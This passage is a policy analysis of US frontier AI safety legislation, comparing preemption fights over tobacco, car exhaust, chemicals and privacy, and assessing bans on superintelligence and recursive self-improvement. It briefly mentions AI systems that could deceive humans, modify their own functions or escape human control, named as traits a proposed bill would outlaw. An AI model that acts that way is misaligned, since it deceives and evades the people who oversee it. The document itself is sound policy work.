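Frazier doubted that New York's attorney general would have enough resources to enforce the RAISE Act or would use them well, and he worried that there were too few independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had similarly objected that states lacked the means to enforce a law as technical as SB 1047. Salib replied that every regulator has a limited budget. That is true, but the federal government still has an advantage here. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

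The states have begun to build some expertise. The amended RAISE Act created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. In November 2026, New York announced a state-backed center at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently and train researchers (Slashdot, 2026, *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program*). Illinois will charge developers for the cost of administering its law. None of these efforts has much of a track record yet.

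The expertise a state needs depends on what its law requires. An ordinary state lawyer can tell whether a company published a plan on time. Deciding whether an auditor did a competent job is harder, and judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information that states don't have. The objection that states lack expertise is therefore weak against SB 53, stronger against the Illinois audits and strongest against the Massachusetts evaluations. States could reduce the problem by relying on federal test results, if CAISI were willing to share them.

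### State law and national security

In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Frazier warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall American AI while the country's adversaries advanced. Similarly, OpenAI says the Massachusetts evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators fear.

The Massachusetts text gives only limited support to that claim. It sets a calendar for evaluations but doesn't require a company to finish one before releasing a model, so OpenAI could release a defensive tool without waiting for the next evaluation. Evaluations could still take up safety staff's time, and a critical public report might make executives hesitate.

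Giving outsiders access to a company's most capable models also creates a security risk. The proposal lets developers require evaluators to work on company premises and forbid them from copying material. It also allows redactions for national security. Those precautions would help, but a state cannot grant evaluators federal security clearances. If evaluators found that a model could help a foreign government attack the power grid, Massachusetts would need federal officials to act on the finding.

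## Do weak first laws lead to stronger ones?

The incremental strategy assumes that a first law will make the second easier to pass. Those who hold out often fear that it will make the second harder to pass. Nobody can test either view on frontier AI, because Congress has not passed a first law on it. But Congress has faced similar choices over cigarettes, car exhaust, industrial chemicals and personal data.

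### How one law changes the politics of the next

Policy feedback is political scientists' term for how a law changes who has power, expertise and an interest in the next law. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes two main mechanisms. A policy gives people resources and incentives, and it gives them information that shapes how they understand a problem.

A partial law could give companies reasons to defend it, which could help or hurt AI safety advocates. A federal audit law, for example, would create firms that earn their living from audits and would lobby to keep the audit requirement. But developers that had won preemption of state laws would have a strong reason to defend that too.

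*When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler's study of public opinion about the Affordable Care Act, argues that laws do not always affect later politics and that other forces can offset the effects they do have. A 2019 issue of the American Academy of Political and Social Science's journal, edited by Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, argues that polarization and inequality have made it much harder for new policies to win broad acceptance. The incremental strategy may therefore be harder today than successes from the 1960s suggest.

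### The cigarette label of 1965

In January 1964 the US surgeon general reported that smoking was a health hazard. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would require health warnings on cigarette packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. The FTC suggested a warning that cigarettes were dangerous and might cause "death from cancer and other diseases".

The tobacco companies turned to Congress. They reportedly decided to accept a weak label on packs if Congress would block the regulation of advertising, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. The resulting law required packs to carry a milder sentence, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." It barred state and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until mid-1969, any warning in advertisements.

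Health organizations had wanted a stronger law. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress' *Cigarette Labeling*, the House voted to permanently ban the FTC from requiring warnings, while the Senate wanted a three-year ban. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, called the Senate bill "at least tolerable" but urged President Johnson to veto the final bill if it included the permanent ban. Negotiators agreed on a four-year ban. The House approved the compromise 286 to 103, and Johnson signed it on July 27, 1965.

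Without the law, smokers might well have seen a blunter warning, including in advertisements, although the companies could have challenged the FTC in court. In a report that the law required, the FTC found "virtually no evidence" that the label Congress chose had a significant effect.

The four-year limit brought Congress back to the subject. In May 1969, as the limit was about to expire, the FTC again proposed warnings in advertisements. Congress responded with a second law, which the Senate approved 75 to 9 in March 1970, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 327* (1970). The law required a new label stating that the surgeon general had determined that smoking "is dangerous to your health", and it banned cigarette advertising on television and radio.

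In return, the industry got broader preemption. The first law had stopped states from requiring health statements in cigarette advertisements. The second stopped them from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on advertising or promotion, and this limit had no end date. The first law's expiry had given both sides a chance to improve their terms.

The change in wording affected court rulings decades later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009). In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the broader clause blocked lawsuits arguing that cigarette advertisements should have carried clearer warnings. The 1965 clause would have allowed those lawsuits. In 2001 the Court struck down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds.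 States could still restrict smoking in public places and ban sales to minors.

The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising also ended the free antismoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry if they ran cigarette commercials. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) calls the ban a strategic error because those messages had influenced viewers more than the commercials had.

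The label laws later helped defeat an attempt at much stronger regulation. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate tobacco under its existing authority over drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 5–4 in 2000. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, and together they formed a distinct system with no role for the FDA. The Court had other reasons, including the FDA's long-standing position that it lacked this power. But the case shows that courts can treat a series of modest laws as a decision by Congress not to go further.

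Some historians judge the 1965 law less harshly. Allan Brandt told the journalist Jordan Friedman that its rules were very weak, but that it showed the political system could regulate a powerful industry. Congress strengthened the warning label within five years and again in 1984, but it kept states from regulating cigarette advertising until 2009, 44 years after the first law.

Congress strengthened another tobacco measure, the ban on smoking on flights, much faster. Smoking became illegal on flights of two hours or less in 1988. Congress extended the ban to flights of up to six hours in 1989 and to all flights to and from the United States in 2000. Glantz and colleagues call this the one unequivocal success against tobacco in Congress. The first ban was narrow, but Congress passed it over the industry's fierce opposition and did not grant preemption in exchange. Flight attendants and passengers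 could also feel the benefit immediately, whereas few people would notice if an AI company improved its safety plan.

### The tobacco deal that health groups refused

By 1997, most states had sued the cigarette companies. On June 20, the companies and a group of state attorneys general proposed a settlement that Congress would have to write into law. The text, which the National Center for Public Policy Research posted as *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997), promised "a total reformation and restructuring" of how companies made and marketed tobacco. The companies would pay $368.5 billion and accept FDA regulation and limits on their advertising in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

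Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the negotiations because he saw a rare chance to win reforms. Many of his allies were furious. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the FTC, described the split in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes*. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a review of the book by a reporter who had covered the fight, distinguishes two groups of opponents:

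- Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, and his allies thought the deal was an industry ploy. They distrusted Washington, preferred state and local action, and wanted to drive the companies into bankruptcy.
- C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, thought Congress could pass a good law. They kept pressing for tougher measures and higher tobacco taxes.

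Koop and Kessler objected to the terms and not to federal legislation itself, which puts them closer to most AI safety groups that have opposed the recent bills. The tobacco dispute still became personal, and one group picketed Myers's office with "wanted" posters that accused him of selling out public health.

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, turned the settlement into a bill, which his committee approved 19 to 1. The bill then grew more expensive for the industry and offered it less legal protection, until the companies withdrew their support. On June 17, 1998, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three short of the 60 votes needed. California Healthline's *Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill* reported that a second vote sent the bill back to committee.

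The health groups' division was only one cause of the bill's defeat. Time's *Up in Smoke* describes how Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky persuaded the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that the party could safely abandon the bill. He argued that defending tobacco would help in close races and that the industry was offering to run advertisements supporting Republican senators. Mike Moore, the Mississippi attorney general who had helped start the litigation, blamed "partisan politics and overreaching" by everybody, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* (1998).

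That November, 46 states settled with the companies on their own for $206 billion. The agreement restricted some marketing but was far narrower than the 1997 proposal, and it could not give the FDA any authority. CancerNetwork's *Activists Worry Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much* reported that John Garrison of the American Lung Association complained that the settlement conceded far too much to the industry. Washington Monthly reports that states generally spent the money on potholes and budget gaps.

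Pertschuk concluded that the movement's leaders "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". But Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the 1997 terms with the laws, regulations, settlements and court judgments of the next six years and found that advocates had won many of the same policies by other routes, along with several that went further. They acknowledge that the FDA still could not regulate tobacco, a large exception. Neither assessment is neutral, since Glantz had led the opposition and Pertschuk wrote partly to vindicate Myers.

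An attempt to give the FDA authority to regulate tobacco failed in 2004. Congress passed a law granting that authority in June 2009, by 307 to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate. Viscusi and Hersch trace the law to the attempt to legislate the 1997 settlement. The 2009 law let the FDA set standards for tobacco products and reduce nicotine, though not to zero. It also let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but only the federal government could set product standards. The companies did not get the protection from lawsuits that they had sought in 1997.

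Advocates who refused the settlement therefore got better terms on lawsuits, but the country went without a federal tobacco regulator for another 11 years. The FDA estimated in 1996 that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If federal regulation had prevented 1% of those deaths, the delay would have led to about 44,000 more deaths. The true number is unknown, and rules that keep teenagers from smoking take decades to reduce deaths.

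The stronger law was also slow to work. It called for graphic warnings on cigarette packs, but a court struck down the FDA's first set in 2012. Lawsuits were still delaying the second set in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

Glantz and colleagues also criticized supporters of the 2009 law for keeping terms they had negotiated years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to dominate government. The 2008 election brought in a president and Congress friendlier to public health, but advocates did not ask for more. By that account, the partial deal limited what advocates asked for even before it became law.

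### Car exhaust and California's exemption

Air pollution law is the best example in favor of the incremental strategy. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mainly gave federal resources to state and local programs. In 1965 Congress let the federal health department set national limits on exhaust from new cars. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then called for a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, and a new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the federal air pollution program that year.

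California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did. Carmakers at first argued that California's smog was a special case and that no one else needed to copy its rules. They began to ask for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered rules of their own.

In 1967 Congress gave the carmakers most of what they wanted by barring states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. California's members of Congress won an exception. The law required federal officials to waive the ban, under certain conditions, for any state that had adopted its own standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), lawmakers thought the industry could cope with one state having different standards. They also expected the rest of the country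 to learn from California, which one congressman called "a unique laboratory".

*Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (Carlson 2008) counts at least nine rounds of vehicle standards under this arrangement. California typically adopted an ambitious rule, and the federal government followed within a year or two. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, the standards cut emissions of several major pollutants by more than 90%.

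Congress also loosened the limits on other states, a good example of policy feedback. The 1970 law made every state responsible for meeting national air quality standards. Many could not meet them without cleaner cars, which preemption barred them from requiring. This gave them a reason to ask Congress for more authority, and in 1977 Congress let them adopt standards identical to California's. Loosening the limits took 10 years, compared with about 40 for cigarette advertising.

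Other causes may explain much of this progress. The first Earth Day, in April 1970, showed how many people cared about pollution. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) argues that older, heavily developed states were already moving toward regulation and gained a competitive advantage by making less developed states meet minimum standards too. If so, Congress might have passed a strong law in 1970 even without the weaker ones.

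California's exemption has also depended on who holds power in Washington. The EPA refused a waiver for the state's greenhouse gas standards in 2007, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that canceled three other waivers.

Carlson suggests trying the same arrangement in other fields, with one state free to experiment and the rest under federal rules. It would be harder to persuade AI developers to accept this. A carmaker could build one version of a car for California and another for everyone else, but training two versions of a frontier model would be much less practical. A strict California rule on training could in effect become the national rule, so developers would gain little from preempting the laws of the other 49 states.

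### The chemical law of 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to restrict dangerous chemicals, but only by the "least burdensome" means. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. After that, the agency hardly used the power. The law left states fairly free to act, and several of them restricted chemicals in products such as baby bottles and furniture. This gave chemical companies a reason to want a stronger federal law that would override the states.

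In May 2013 Senators Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a compromise bill that would have blocked new state restrictions on a chemical as soon as the EPA named it a high priority, possibly years before any federal rule took effect. The Environmental Defense Fund worked with the sponsors to improve the bill, while the Environmental Working Group and others attacked it. Senator Barbara Boxer of California led the opposition in Congress, mainly because of what her state would lose.

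The negotiations lasted three years. In May 2016 the House passed the final version 403 to 12. The Senate approved it by voice vote in June, and President Obama signed it on June 22. Under the new law, the EPA no longer had to choose the least burdensome rule, and it had deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market.

Preemption remained but became narrower. States generally cannot add restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating it, but they regain that power if the agency misses its deadline. Once the EPA issues a rule or finds a chemical safe, states cannot regulate the same risks differently without an exemption or a waiver. The law preserved restrictions that states adopted before April 22, 2016, and actions under some older state laws, including California's law on warning labels for toxic chemicals.

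The split among environmental groups seems to have been more productive than the split over tobacco. Opponents made the original preemption terms hard to pass, while the Environmental Defense Fund worked with the sponsors and could tell them what would make the bill acceptable. The companies also kept negotiating, perhaps because state restrictions were still spreading. No one can say how much each group contributed. The Environmental Working Group still considered the final law too weak.

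In 2019 the EPA used its new authority to ban methylene chloride, a solvent that had killed dozens of people, in consumer paint strippers. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile asbestos, the last type still imported. The 2016 law led to its first ban within three years. But an agency's power to act is little help if the conditions for using it are too strict, and Congress took 40 years to fix that problem in the 1976 law.

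### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

In 2022, House members from both parties wrote the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. It would have limited the personal data companies could collect, banned discriminatory uses of it, and let people sue over some violations. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans.

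The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022, and both votes against it came from California Democrats. In September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, declined to support it as written because it might give Californians less protection than their own law. Senator Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the enforcement provisions were too weak. The bill never reached the House floor.

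Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, released a new proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. A revised draft in June dropped its civil rights protections, and civil rights groups that had been friendly to the bill turned against it. House Republican leaders also disliked it, partly because it would have let people sue. McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee's markup on June 27, just before it was due to begin.

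Preemption helped stop the first bill and was still in dispute in 2024, but civil rights and lawsuits had more to do with the final collapse.

Five states had passed comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee voted in 2022, and about 19 had by the end of 2024. Most of the new laws did not go further than California's, and many copied a weaker Virginia law that technology companies found easier to accept. People in the other 31 or so states had neither a comprehensive state law nor a federal one.

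The privacy case differs from that of the frontier safety laws, where Illinois built on California's law within a year by adding audits. Advocates who hold out are relying on states to pass more laws and to make them stronger, and the privacy case gives them little reason to expect both.

### When state pressure produces a federal law

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment's study of earlier technologies, found that when Congress overrides state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal rule. Such laws are most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. The best time for a deal seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are well established.

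Nutrition labeling followed this pattern. In the late 1980s many states considered labeling bills, and food companies asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared that federal rules would be weak and enforcement distant. Congress responded with tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The first Bush administration supported them, though it had been skeptical of preemption.

The opposite happened with labels on genetically modified food. Vermont passed a law requiring them in 2014, and about half the states had similar bills or ballot initiatives pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect in 2016, Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that experts broadly agreed the foods posed no additional risk, so Vermont's rule had few defenders outside the labeling movement.

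State laws can therefore push Congress to pass a law, but not necessarily a strong one. Frontier AI safety rules have more expert support than Vermont's GMO labels had, which makes a weak federal replacement harder to justify. But the companies affected are very rich, and experts disagree about how large the risks are.

When their study appeared in September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the feared chaos of conflicting state laws had not happened. No state had a frontier safety law in force. By December 2026 three states had enacted one, so by the study's reasoning the conditions for a federal deal have improved.

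The study also warned that a single federal regulator might disappoint supporters of preemption. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both give their industries fairly uniform rules, and critics accuse both of slowing innovation too much. This could give safety advocates some encouragement, because a federal agency can become stricter than the states it replaced. But both agencies can refuse a company permission to proceed, while neither House AI bill would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

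### What the outcomes have in common

The table sorts the cases by whether, under the first law, states could still adopt stricter rules and an agency could tighten the federal rules. Where Congress rejected a bill, the table shows the situation without the bill.

| First law or failed bill | Could states go further? | Could an agency tighten the rules? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cigarette labels, 1965** | Not on warnings | No | A firmer label and broader preemption after 5 years; FDA regulation after 44 |
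| **Tobacco bill, failed in 1998** | Yes, except on cigarette labels and advertising | No | State and local gains; FDA regulation after 11 years |
| **Car exhaust, 1965 and 1967** | Only California | Yes | A much stronger law by 1970; more freedom for other states in 1977 |
| **Chemicals, 1976** | Mostly | Yes, but under conditions that made it very hard | A stronger law after 40 years |
| **Chemicals, 2016** | Partly | Yes | First federal ban after 3 years |
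| **Privacy bills, failed in 2022 and 2024** | Yes | Only under the FTC's general powers | More state laws, but few as strong as California's |

The results were best for car exhaust, where one state could still experiment and a federal agency could adopt what worked, and worst for cigarette labels, where Congress barred both the states and the FTC from requiring stronger warnings. Policy feedback would predict this, because lawmakers will hear mostly from the industry that benefits from the current rule unless someone outside Congress can show that a stronger one is practical.

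The FRONTIER Act falls between these two cases. It would let the Commerce Department raise the standards for safety plans, much as the health department and later the EPA could tighten exhaust limits. But it would restrict every state on three subjects, with no exception like California's. If the Commerce Department were reluctant to act, states could not demonstrate a better audit rule for Congress to copy.

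The six cases in the table are too few to establish a general rule. They are well known partly because they turned out very well or very badly, and anyone can add others that suit an argument. Washington Monthly cites the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which Lyndon Johnson repeatedly weakened to get it through the Senate. The act did little at first, but Congress passed a far stronger one seven years later. Supporters of compromise often cite this example, though the civil rights movement's protests in between may have mattered much more than the first law.

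The older fields also changed more slowly than AI does. A cigarette in 2009 was about as dangerous as one in 1965, so a late law still addressed the original problem. An AI law could be out of date within a year or two.

Congress took about five years to strengthen even the cigarette warning label and the first car exhaust law, so an advocate who expects catastrophically dangerous models within two years can't count on Congress passing a stronger law in time.

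## Do demands for a ban or pause help smaller bills?

Some campaigners want Congress to ban or pause the development of the most advanced AI, which it is very unlikely to do soon. Their demands could still affect smaller bills. A senator who has just heard a proposal to send AI developers to prison for 20 years may find a duty to publish safety plans reasonable by comparison, or may decide that everyone who worries about AI is an extremist.

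### How radicals affect moderates

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for a radical group's influence on the success of more moderate groups. The effect is positive when the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative when outsiders blame them for what the radicals say or do. Outsiders may consider a group radical because of its objectives, rhetoric or tactics, as Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects*.

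Radical demands and radical tactics don't always go together. A researcher who politely asks senators for a worldwide halt to AI development is making a radical demand with moderate tactics. Someone who blocks a highway to get a bus lane is doing the reverse.

Herbert Haines made the first systematic study of the effect in a 1988 book on the American civil rights movement. He tracked the outside income of seven organizations from 1952 to 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review, reports that the moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957 and that the whole movement's income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the two most radical groups received less. Haines concluded that the radicals had prompted white donors to support the moderates.

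The data are poor because Haines had to estimate or omit 46% of the income figures. The trends could also have other causes. Television viewers in the 1960s saw police attack peaceful marchers, which could have increased donations even without radical groups.

Haines also looked at legislation. Four major laws that Congress passed in 1964 and 1965, including the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, met long-standing demands of the moderate groups. He argued that officials chose those demands over the radicals' alternatives. Morgan names the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as examples of these radicals, but the Panthers formed only in October 1966, after all four laws had passed.

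### Separating demands from tactics

Historical studies can't easily show that radicals caused moderates' success, because some radicals turn to extreme tactics when moderates are already winning support. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments involving 2,772 people. Each participant read about two activist groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics but kept the description of the second, moderate group the same.

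The first experiment, with about 1,100 participants, dealt with animal rights. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw animal blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers.

The second experiment, with about 1,650 people, was about the climate. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

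The table shows average support for the second, moderate group. The experiments used different scales, so the two columns are not comparable.

| The first group had | Animal rights experiment | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate tactics** | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| **Radical tactics** | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| **Moderate demands** | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| **Radical demands** | 5.15 | 71.5 |

Reading about radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by a small amount, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. About 54% of the time, a randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a randomly chosen participant who had not.

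Radical demands had no statistically significant effect on support in either experiment. They did make people identify somewhat more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate one. The climate results don't rule out a small gain in support, of about three points.

The radical groups lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when it asked for better farm conditions and 2.53 when it asked for an end to eating animals. So an extreme demand can greatly reduce support for the group that makes it without measurably helping moderates.

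These experiments may also exaggerate the positive effect. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge could sharpen the contrast between them. Opponents of a movement often try to convince people that two such groups are the same, but nobody did this in the experiments.

### The Just Stop Oil surveys

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, looked for the effect during a real campaign. In November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed structures above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for several days. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends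 of the Earth.

The survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protests, so some of the increase may have had other causes. Earlier polls for the same organization, taken around Just Stop Oil's protests in April 2022, found no loss of support for climate policies.

Just Stop Oil's main demand was that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Friends of the Earth also opposed new projects, and the Labour Party won the 2024 election on a promise to issue no new exploration licenses. The surveys therefore show what may happen when a group uses disruptive tactics for a fairly ordinary demand, whereas most campaigners for an AI ban use conventional tactics for a more radical one.

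Apart from Haines's four laws, this evidence is about donors and the public. Members of Congress know more than survey participants about the groups behind a bill, and they also have to consider party leaders and industry. A voter gives up nothing by liking a moderate group a little more, but a senator who votes for an AI bill with preemption may have to give up state laws that constituents value.

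### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, first tried a less direct way to slow AI. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI.

On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a much more radical bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* said it would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". They released the text on September 23. It has four main parts:

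- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- a requirement for companies to submit plans before developing an advanced system and to get federal approval before releasing it
- an instruction to seek international agreements banning superintelligence

Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

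Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The first definition is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes systems that only match humans.

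The bill would also ban "precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). The ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research also counts. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits (Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026)). The sponsors said in their press release that current models can already automate research. By that description, the bill would outlaw frontier models that companies already sell, even though Casar said it would not pause all AI.

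The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Sanders-Casar bill would require them to get permission first. Requiring permission would meet one of the main objections to both House bills, but it would also give Congress much more to disagree about.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress saw the bill as a top priority and wanted potential Democratic presidential candidates to take it up.

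Some people who favor strong regulation opposed the Sanders-Casar bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, could accept a pause of several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, rejected a permanent ban by one country as too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". The sponsors partly answer this objection by seeking international agreements, though the domestic ban would take effect without them.

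### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

In November Casar proposed a smaller bill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans.

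When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to his September bill. Reason notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a definition, because developers already use AI for much of their ordinary research. Congress would have to decide how much AI help to allow, and inspectors would need a way to measure it inside a company.

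Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had planned a similar bill in late September. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, his Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw self-improving systems until the government had safeguards in place, and violators could face criminal charges.

A skinny bill could appeal to advocates on both sides of the dispute over partial laws. It would be smaller than a ban on superintelligence but would stop one of the most dangerous activities instead of requiring companies to describe their precautions. It also would not need to override state laws, although members of Congress who want preemption might still demand it for their votes.

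### Why some groups want a halt

In a communications strategy published in 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and believed that nothing less would be enough. It worried that the usual political bargaining would leave laws meant to prevent human extinction "ground down into ineffective compromises".

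The institute's leaders think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a developer could follow an excellent safety plan, pass every audit and still cause the catastrophe. The institute therefore expects strong enough laws to pass only once lawmakers understand that danger. Its president, Nate Soares, argued in 2025 that advocates should state the danger plainly, because people who sound embarrassed by their own concerns are less convincing. Soares means the call for a halt sincerely and isn't using it to make an audit law look mild.

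But the same strategy included what the institute called a less dramatic request, that governments build an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down AI development later if they decide to. A partial law could help if it gave officials the means to find and stop dangerous training. Location checks on AI chips would help them do that, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders might too, but published safety plans would help much less.

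ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years and prohibiting AI systems that improve other AI systems, much as Casar's skinny bill would. The group's main method is to brief lawmakers individually about the risk of extinction. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign, but the campaign statement called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban. ControlAI was evidently willing to collect support for a smaller demand than those in its plan.

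PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause development of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its volunteers worry most about a race between companies and countries. Safety plans and audits would do little to slow that race, and a company that paused alone could fall behind.

All three organizations lobby, publish and hold lawful protests. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, groups that made radical demands but used tactics like these did not measurably change support for moderates. Stop AI, a smaller group whose members have faced arrest for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is closer to the type of group that did change support. The experiments give no reason to expect that calls for a pause alone will make an audit law much more or less popular.

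### Have smaller AI bills gained or lost?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about an AI ban changes people's opinion of a smaller AI law. Researchers could run one fairly easily by showing half the participants a description of the Sanders-Casar bill before asking everyone about the FRONTIER Act. Running the same test on congressional staff would be harder but more useful.

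The history of the Senate talks doesn't settle the question either. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, and a week later reporters were describing momentum toward a bipartisan safety bill. Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill on September 23, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. Their bill may have helped or hurt the talks, but the warnings from AI company employees, the approaching election and the senators' own disagreements could also explain these events.

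Sponsor counts are no better as evidence. The FRONTIER Act still had only its original six sponsors in September, but that was too early to show much. Common Dreams reported that members of both parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a milder bill based on voluntary guidelines, on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Because the ban only became public that day, it can't have persuaded the milder bill's sponsors to write theirs.

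Statements from moderates offer slightly more evidence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He could present his own group as the reasonable alternative, which is consistent with a positive flank effect. Simpson and colleagues suspect that moderates benefit more when they openly distance themselves from radicals in this way. But no lawmaker has publicly said that the proposed ban made a smaller bill easier to support.

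When he criticized the ban, Marcus recommended wording from Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute. Under that proposal, companies could develop more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems. This is much stricter than the FRONTIER Act, yet Marcus presented it as less overbearing than the ban. The ban may have made it easier to call a licensing system moderate, but it didn't change Marcus's view, since he had wanted an AI agency for years.

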